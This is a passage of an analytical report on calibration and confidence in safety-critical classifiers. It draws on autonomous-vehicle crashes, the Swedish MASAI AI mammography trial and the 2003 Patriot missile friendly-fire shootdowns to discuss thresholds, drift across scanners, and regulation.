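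Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, though there is little evidence from its own cars. Other vehicles had rear-ended them in 25 of 37 earlier incidents, but the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had also changed other parts of the system, so this is weak evidence of what removing the delay would do on faster roads.

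The landing rule from the first section applies here with two thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that gentle braking is a millionth as bad as hitting a pedestrian and needless hard braking is a thousandth as bad. The car should brake gently once the chance of a collision exceeds one in a million, provided that slowing down now would prevent it, and brake hard only above one in 1,000. At one in 10,000, it should brake gently. A label of "bicycle" or "other" alone is not enough to choose between these responses, and a badly calibrated probability could put the car on the wrong side of a threshold.

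Gentle braking is enough only if it starts early. In Tempe, the braking needed to stop rose from 1.8 to 8.4 m/s² in 4.4 seconds, so waiting for the classification to settle meant the car needed emergency braking instead. A human backup also needs time to react, which studies cited in Exponent's review for Cruise put at two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. An alert at the start of Uber's one-second delay would probably have come too late for an inattentive operator, but one given when the labels began to switch might have been early enough.

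### What the road-vehicle standards ask

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash, and Uber's system logged no failures in the Tempe crash. ISO 26262, the car industry's long-established functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions, so it does not fully cover a working system that misinterprets a scene. Three newer documents address that gap.

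ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Manufacturers who follow it look for functional insufficiencies, such as a perception system that cannot recognise certain objects, and for the triggering conditions that make them dangerous. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. In Tempe, a triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road in the middle of a block. Koopman uses the same idea to explain how the Cruise car could cause harm when nothing in it was broken.

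ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the quality and completeness of its data, and design measures that limit the effects of wrong outputs. The manufacturer must then use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A reliability curve could be part of that evidence, particularly if the car's behaviour depends on a confidence threshold.

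UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a particular vehicle is acceptably safe. Its prompts cover perception and machine learning, including false and missed detections. A developer using it would have to defend assumptions like Uber's that an unknown object stays still. Uber's assumption would have been hard to defend because its system sometimes labelled a walking person as unknown.

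None of the three sets a maximum calibration error. The manufacturer decides how much perception uncertainty matters for a given design and must justify that decision. This flexibility is useful because a miscalibrated label for a distant tree may have no effect. But it also lets a manufacturer rely on overall error rates without examining confident errors separately, as the draft aviation standard does.

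### US regulators and driverless services in 2026

US car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which yet sets a required level of performance for automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began work on such a standard on 10 March 2026. Any such standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective tests, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

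In June 2026 the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. NHTSA had sought comments on a draft that required manufacturers to submit a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. NHTSA's July summary of this work does not mention perception uncertainty or calibration, though a safety case could include both.

For now, federal oversight depends heavily on responding to crashes. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on these reports and on those about driver-assistance systems contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. These figures leave out misclassifications that cause no crash. If the woman in Tempe had crossed two seconds earlier, the same sequence of labels might not have led to a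 report.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has had several recalls in 2026. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven past ramp closures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two more recalls in November apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

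It is unclear whether misclassification caused any of these incidents. A car might fail to recognise a row of cones, or recognise it and still plan a route through. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing the repeated entries into construction zones, but did not name a technical cause. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. This amounts to abstaining on a whole class of road, and it prevents further freeway incidents whichever part of the system was at fault.

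Waymo's cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to company figures that Rivers cites. This is more direct evidence of safety than any calibration score because it measures actual harm. But the figure is an average, and closed freeway lanes make up so little of the driving that a recurring failure there would barely change it.

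## Breast screening with an AI risk score

A classifier can also do harm slowly, by reducing the attention a person gives an image. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the images that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish national programme to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

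### Who gets a second reader

The software, Transpara, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes how an earlier version worked. That version evened out differences in image intensity between scanner makes, then used separate neural networks to look for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. The most suspicious finding set the score for the whole examination.

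In the trial, the score determined how radiologists read the image:

| Score | Band | Readers | Suspicious areas marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | No |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |

The software also flagged the top 1% or so as "extra high risk". The researchers told readers to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to produce a score in 0.7% of examinations, and those women got the usual two readers, which is a good fallback when a classifier abstains.

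The score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists found cancer in only 7% of those with the top score of 10. The manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score, but 21% scored 1 and 7% scored 10. The Swedish images or women may have differed from those the manufacturer used to set the scale, which could explain the discrepancy.

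If a cancer wrongly gets a low score, one radiologist still looks at the images, but there is no second reader and the software doesn't mark the suspicious area. The radiologist may also look less carefully, because the score is visible from the start. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence readers. They expected readers who knew that a group contained few cancers to raise fewer false alarms, and readers of high-scoring images to miss fewer cancers. But if a woman's cancer scores 3, the low score gives the radiologist a reason to dismiss a faint irregularity.

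### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

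| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
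| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 12% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Allegretto's news report, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, says the findings suggest a 12% reduction, but that figure is only the best single estimate.

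The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 with AI and 93 without. Random allocation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the other 65 probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undetected at the end of follow-up. Some of those would turn up at the next screening. Others might never have caused illness, and finding such cancers only exposes women to needless treatment.

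The types of cancer suggest that earlier detection explains much of the difference. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless.

Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI). The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that the software gives these tumours lower scores. But lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. If the software did score them too low, the errors would all affect patients with this type of cancer, and would not be visible in the 29% overall increase in detection.

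### What the trial tests

MASAI tested several changes together, including the score, the marks, the readers' knowledge of the score and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, so it cannot show which of them helped radiologists find the additional cancers. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same software on the control group's images. This should show whether radiologists who can see the score raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring images and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones.

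The results depended heavily on the radiologists' judgment. Among the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added about 300 women to the 861 recalled in the AI group. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only they could read examinations alone. A less experienced team might have had different results with the same scores.

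The radiologists' use of the software may also have changed over time. The gain in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think this increase could reflect practice and growing trust in the software. Greater trust helps when the score is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could eventually turn into over-reliance.

The trial did not test calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, because the software gave no probabilities. If the manufacturer relabelled the scores, keeping them in the same order, and the hospital moved its cut-offs to match, the same women would get two readers. The results would also be the same, unless the new labels changed how radiologists read. The trial therefore shows that the software ranked images well enough and that the cut-offs suited this hospital, but it does not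 show that the same cut-offs would suit another hospital.

### Ten thousand women

Lång and colleagues also published the number of women and cancers at each score, which shows how often each band contained a cancer that radiologists found. For every 10,000 women in the AI group, the figures come to:

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Chance of a cancer being found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
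| 1–7 | 7,617 | 65 | 1.5 | 1 in 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1,588 | 45 | 7.5 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 719 | 104 | 52 | 1 in 14 |

(The software gave no score to the other 76.)

The low band held three quarters of the women but only 2.5% of the cancers found. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, one radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer in this band. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 9% more at this trial's rates. If the increase were also 9% in the low band, second readers would spend over 1,000 hours there on each additional cancer, so it seems sensible to use them elsewhere.

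Suppose a hospital treats a low score as a 1-in-5,077 chance of cancer, but a new scanner lowers the scores and the true chance in the low band becomes 1 in 1,000. The band would then contain 7.6 cancers per 10,000 women screened instead of 1.5, or one in eight of all the cancers. This would add only 0.0006 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and even an ECE of 0.01 would be excellent for an image classifier, so a hospital that looked only at the ECE would probably never notice the change.

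The harm from this depends on who else looks at the image. In the MASAI arrangement, a radiologist still reads the examinations for all six misplaced cancers. Losing the second reader would mean missing about half a cancer per 10,000 women, plus any that the first reader dismissed because of the low score or the missing marks. Lång and colleagues list another proposed arrangement, in which software alone reads the low-scoring examinations, and this would miss all 7.6 cancers per 10,000 women.

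Even a trial this large gives only a rough estimate of how safe the low band is. Six cancers among 30,464 women are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 2,300. No score from 1 to 7 had more than one cancer, so the data cannot show that a score of 1 is safer than a score of 7.

The table also leaves out cancers that the readers missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10 with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. If that share applied to the trial, single readers would have missed eight or nine cancers per 10,000 women, about as many as they found. Many of these would have been invisible at the time, since in earlier studies only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

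### Compared with a landing error

A missed cancer harms one woman over months or years, whereas a wrong decision to land can kill everyone on board within seconds. There is also often another chance to detect the cancer. Sweden invites women under 55 to screening every 18 months and older women every two years, so the next screening may find the tumour while it is still easy to treat.

Sometimes a tumour causes symptoms before the next screening and is diagnosed as an interval cancer. In the AI group, 38 of the roughly 82 interval cancers were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise at an advanced tumour stage, compared with 44 of the 338 cancers found at screening. Delay explains only part of this gap, because fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screenings.

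The slowness makes a fault harder to notice. Investigators know at once after a crash that something went wrong, but a hospital whose software has started to score cancers too low might learn of it only when enough interval cancers had reached the cancer registry. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial in December 2022. Meanwhile, the same fault affects every woman screened. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, the scanner in the example above would put about 60 additional cancers in the low band annually.

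### The same score on another scanner

MASAI used one model of scanner, made by GE. Several studies show that the cut-off score above which an image counts as suspicious can fail on one scanner if it was chosen on another. Researchers in this field often use "calibration" to mean choosing this cut-off.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a different product, ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme. Cancers that radiologists had found had a median score of 75 on Siemens scanners, 74 on GE scanners and 28 on Philips scanners. With one cut-off for all three makes, the software would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers on Philips scanners, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens scanners. A separate cut-off for Philips reduced the misses to eight, but that figure is probably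 too optimistic because Blum and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same images. According to an executive at the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners.

It would be wrong to conclude that Philips scanners are the problem. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish images, and all three did better on Philips images than on GE ones. The researchers then chose cut-offs on one make and applied them to the other:

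| Cut-off chosen on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | GE | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| GE | Philips | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |

The case in the first row is more dangerous because the hospital would see a welcome drop in false alarms while the software missed up to a third of the cancers it should have flagged.

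The AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, can miss this kind of shift completely. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen examination without cancer, so for a given scanner it depends only on the order of the scores. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) reports AUROCs for Norway that look close, at 0.927 on Siemens scanners and 0.895 on GE ones. If every score on the GE scanners fell by half, their AUROC would still be 0.895, but a cut-off shared with the Siemens scanners would miss many more cancers.

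Scores can also drift when a hospital keeps the same scanner. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, describes a UK programme where the AI's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0% after staff adjusted the AI to local images, then roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography software. Such changes are probably common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2026) found that image-processing versions and settings varied between sites and over time across 498 UK machines, though it did not measure the effect on any AI system.

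Updates to the AI also change what a score means. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, the newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, an improvement on the older one's 87.1%. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 did not change. Any hospital that installs the newer version has different score bands from the ones MASAI tested.

Hospitals can watch for drift, but they have to use substitutes for the outcome they care about. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run at two British services in which the AI did not affect patients' care. The researchers reviewed the AI's cut-off after two weeks, using the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. A ceiling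 like this can reveal a large rise in false alarms, but it would not reveal the missed cancers in the first row of the Schurz table. In MASAI, Lång and colleagues checked that overall recalls did not fall below the clinic's earlier rate of 2.1%. A programme needs both checks, and probably separate ones for each scanner.

### Reporting guidelines and device rules

Medicine has a longer tradition of checking calibration than aviation does, at least for models that output a probability. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in the BMJ in 2024, lists what researchers should report about clinical prediction models, including those based on machine learning. The list includes how they measured performance, with calibration, discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) and clinical usefulness as examples. Because the checklist only covers reporting, developers of a badly calibrated model can comply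 as long as they publish the results.

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model, and ACR O-RADS in a Selected Surgical Cohort of Adnexal Masses* (2026) reports the calibration of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a mass on or near an ovary is malignant. The researchers fitted a line relating the true log-odds of cancer to the log-odds that ADNEX predicted. A perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. ADNEX had a slope of 1.022 but an intercept of 0.865, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of about 20%. All the women had been selected for surgery, which may explain why cancer was more common than predicted. The groups with the lowest predicted risk had so few cancers that their true cancer rate was very uncertain, as it was in MASAI's low band.

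A mammography score may escape this scrutiny because it isn't presented as a probability. Blum and colleagues followed STARD, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which focuses on sensitivity, specificity and cut-offs. That suits software that sorts images into "suspicious" and "not suspicious". But a hospital that uses the score to decide which women's mammograms get one reader, or none, relies on the cancer rate in each score band, so someone should be required to measure that rate.

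In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. It issued final guidance in December 2024 on change control plans, which let a manufacturer get specified future changes to a model authorised in advance. Draft guidance followed in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, including monitoring after release. FDA guidance consists of recommendations and does not bind manufacturers. (In Europe, the EU AI Act's accuracy requirements extend to many medical devices.)

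The FDA was still looking for good ways to do the monitoring at the end of 2025. In a request for public comment that closed on 1 December 2025, it asked for approaches to "detect, assess, and mitigate performance changes over time" in real-world use (FDA, 2025). The announcement does not mention calibration, although such monitoring would need to detect changes such as a shift in the cancer rate at a given score.

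A £10 million trial in England may provide better evidence about low scores. It launched in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them had AI-supported reading with bands and cancer rates like MASAI's, radiologists would find about 50 cancers in the low band, enough to estimate the band's overall cancer rate to within roughly 30%. If those cancers were divided among several makes of scanner, there would again be only a handful for each.

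## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and shot them down. It destroyed a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Soldiers who doubt a missile warning may have only a minute to decide, and waiting could kill them, whereas a radiologist who doubts a low score can study the mammogram for longer or recall the woman for more tests.

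Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them using rules that engineers wrote. The software used no machine learning in 2003, so confident errors are not unique to neural networks. A label without a statement of doubt has much the same effect as one with a confidence of 1.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

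### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and British and American witness statements. The Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, apparently coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the crew fired in self-defence.

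The software's rules covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the system analysed. Engineers had based the rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched them. A rule for a weapon the enemy does not have can only cause false alarms. The British board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

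In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. A missing reply is ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will send one. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit may not have displayed. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any signal during the mission.

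The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but did not have the codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Mode 1 might have given the crew a second chance to identify the Tornado, unless the power failure had stopped the aircraft from replying in either mode. The software also used the missing reply as one of its criteria for an enemy missile, so the crew could not treat it as an independent check on the label.

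The crew had little else to check the system's classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove's article gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may cover different intervals, but the board's comes from the most detailed published inquiry. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training taught them to react quickly,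 engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's equipment than the British board did. It attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules and the classification criteria among eight contributory factors.

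### The F/A-18

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the second shootdown. Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile and told its command centre. The command centre designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

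The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The summary did not explain how they had mistaken a jet for a missile.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, commanders put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before it fired. Patriot then reported a ballistic missile, a false track later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

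Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile, found nothing, and locked on to the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. This differs from the official account, in which the batteries misidentified the aircraft itself.

The source of the interference is less certain. MIT Technology Review reported a suggestion by Theodore Postol of MIT that nearby batteries had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the system matched with real aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) accepts that false tracks contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown but says they had nothing to do with the Tornado's. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

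If interference did create the track, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose that before any report, the odds are 4,000 to 1 that an object is friendly, and that a battery is 100 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the probability of a missile to 2.4%, and a second, independent report raises it to 71%. But if the same interference produces false reports from both batteries, the probability stays near 2.4% after the second report.

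### A label without an error rate

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, describes a console that showed friendly objects in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. The published accounts of the two shootdowns give no figure for how likely a label was to be wrong. Other military software, such as Horizon, a demonstration aid for naval sonar supervisors, has combined uncertain information into a measure of confidence in a target's classification (*A Target Classification Decision Aid*, 2013).

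Patriot crews had no reliable estimate of the overall error rate either. Operational tests had revealed misclassifications, but Hawley found in his 2007 study that this information had not reached operator training or procedures. During the war, units in different places did not tell one another about anomalies they saw, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003).

During the war, US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The labels they acted on were therefore wrong in two of 11 engagements, or 18%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

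Patriot's error rate per aircraft could still have been very low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistaken shots are a tiny fraction of those observations but a large fraction of the 11 engagements. A manufacturer could truthfully report that Patriot almost never fired on a friendly aircraft, but a crew would be badly wrong to conclude that a missile on the screen was almost certainly real.

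Even the 18% figure is an average over two kinds of label. The only US engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to establish an error rate, but it shows why crews would need a separate figure for each label.

### Experiments with displayed confidence

Showing operators a confidence score can make them more careful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer care in which participants trusted the AI system less and agreed with it less when its confidence was low. They trusted it slightly more when its confidence was high. The paper also cites an earlier study in which pilots were less likely to follow recommendations blindly when they could see the system's confidence change in real time.

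However, low confidence also made the diagnoses take longer. A clinician usually has the extra time, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide may not.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. People who received the uncertainty explanation were almost as confident when the AI's advice was wrong (5.76) as when it was right (5.80).

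Across the three groups, people were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, but they suggest that an overconfident system could make its users overconfident too.

People can also trust a system too little, which in air defence could mean ignoring a real missile. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they could have expected to do much better by simply following it. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was then 48.8%.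 The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by the reported statistics.

The task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is closer to a Patriot crew's. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public had seven or ten seconds to classify partly or fully obscured aircraft. After making a first choice, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong. The researchers labelled each adviser as high or low confidence to indicate how much testing and training it had undergone. The experiment therefore concerns trust in a well-tested adviser, and cannot show whether people under time pressure make good use of a probability for a single aircraft.

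*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic controllers in the UK, found that they work safely with tools that are not completely dependable because they can recognise unreliable behaviour and know how to work around it. Patriot crews had much less chance to learn to do this. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

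None of these experiments tested a Patriot crew with a calibrated display, so it is unknown whether such a display would have saved either aircraft. A display showing a 98% chance that the Tornado was a missile would presumably have made the crew even more willing to fire.

### When holding fire can also kill

Unlike a needless go-around, a decision to hold fire on a real missile can kill the battery's crew, or the people they are defending. Let p be the probability that the object is a missile, m the number of people the missile would kill, and f the number aboard if it is a friendly aircraft. Counting only deaths, and assuming that the interceptor always works, the crew should fire if

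p × m > (1 − p) × f, which means p > f/(f + m).

Suppose an anti-radiation missile would kill four soldiers, and a friendly aircraft that could be mistaken for it carries two people. The Patriot crew should fire if the probability of a missile is above one in three. If the possible threat is a ballistic missile that could kill 1,000 people, they should fire at anything above about one in 500. Bertuccelli similarly compares thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

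The first case also shows what miscalibration costs in each direction:

| True chance of a missile | Stated chance | Decision | Expected deaths | With the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Fire | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10% | Hold fire | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Underconfidence does more harm than overconfidence here, the opposite of the landing rule in the first section. A Patriot battery needs a probability that is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

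The closest equivalent to a go-around was to watch the object for longer before firing. That would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. But a crew can safely wait only if the object is not a missile about to hit them, so the time they have to check the label depends on whether the label is correct.

After each shootdown, commanders tried to make the default safer. After the first, they ordered launchers kept on standby so that they could check a target again before firing. In Hawley's account, this order helped cause the second shootdown, because returning the launchers to ready started an automatic engagement. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to intercept, and Patriot did not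 fire again during the war.

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Ding writes that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

### What the inquiries recommended

The British board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed the board's work also recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would make a missing IFF reply a more reliable sign of an enemy aircraft.

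The Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and to give returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted air-defence systems to share information better. Most broadly, it recommended giving operators more control over engagements, with changes to software, displays and training. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but no such attacks had occurred in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered engaged enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

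The full report, much of which is classified, also recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises", as quoted in Hawley's 2007 study. The US Army's own board criticised the existing training as "rote drills" and asked for a reassessment of how much expertise the system required.

None of the published recommendations asks for a figure showing how likely each label is to be wrong, although better displays could have included one. (EASA's much later objectives on crew information at least cover procedures for low-confidence outputs.)

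The changes that followed were only partly successful. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of firing decisions and began to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and operational tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003. Hawley puts much of the emphasis on the crews' expertise. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. He blames a development process in which operators' feedback came too late to change the design. Hawley also criticises this process.

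Giving people more control does not by itself prevent such errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding recounts that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack.

In December 2024 another US warship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for an incoming missile, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The ship also fired at a second jet and missed. Investigators found no mechanical failure and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes, and its watch team did not properly understand when they would happen. As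 in the Tornado shootdown, the people judging the warning knew too little about which friendly aircraft were in the sky.

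## What a requirement for calibrated outputs could secure

The Patriot crews had no figure for how often a label was wrong. A regulator could make sure that users of newer systems have one by requiring calibrated outputs from every safety-critical classifier. EASA's safety-assessment steps do not yet mention calibration.

The main argument for requiring calibrated outputs is that other parts of a system treat the stated confidence as accurate. As the earlier examples showed, an overconfident camera can pass a landing threshold, outweigh better instruments in a navigation filter and prevent a go-around. People may also feel surer of their own decisions when an AI reports higher confidence.

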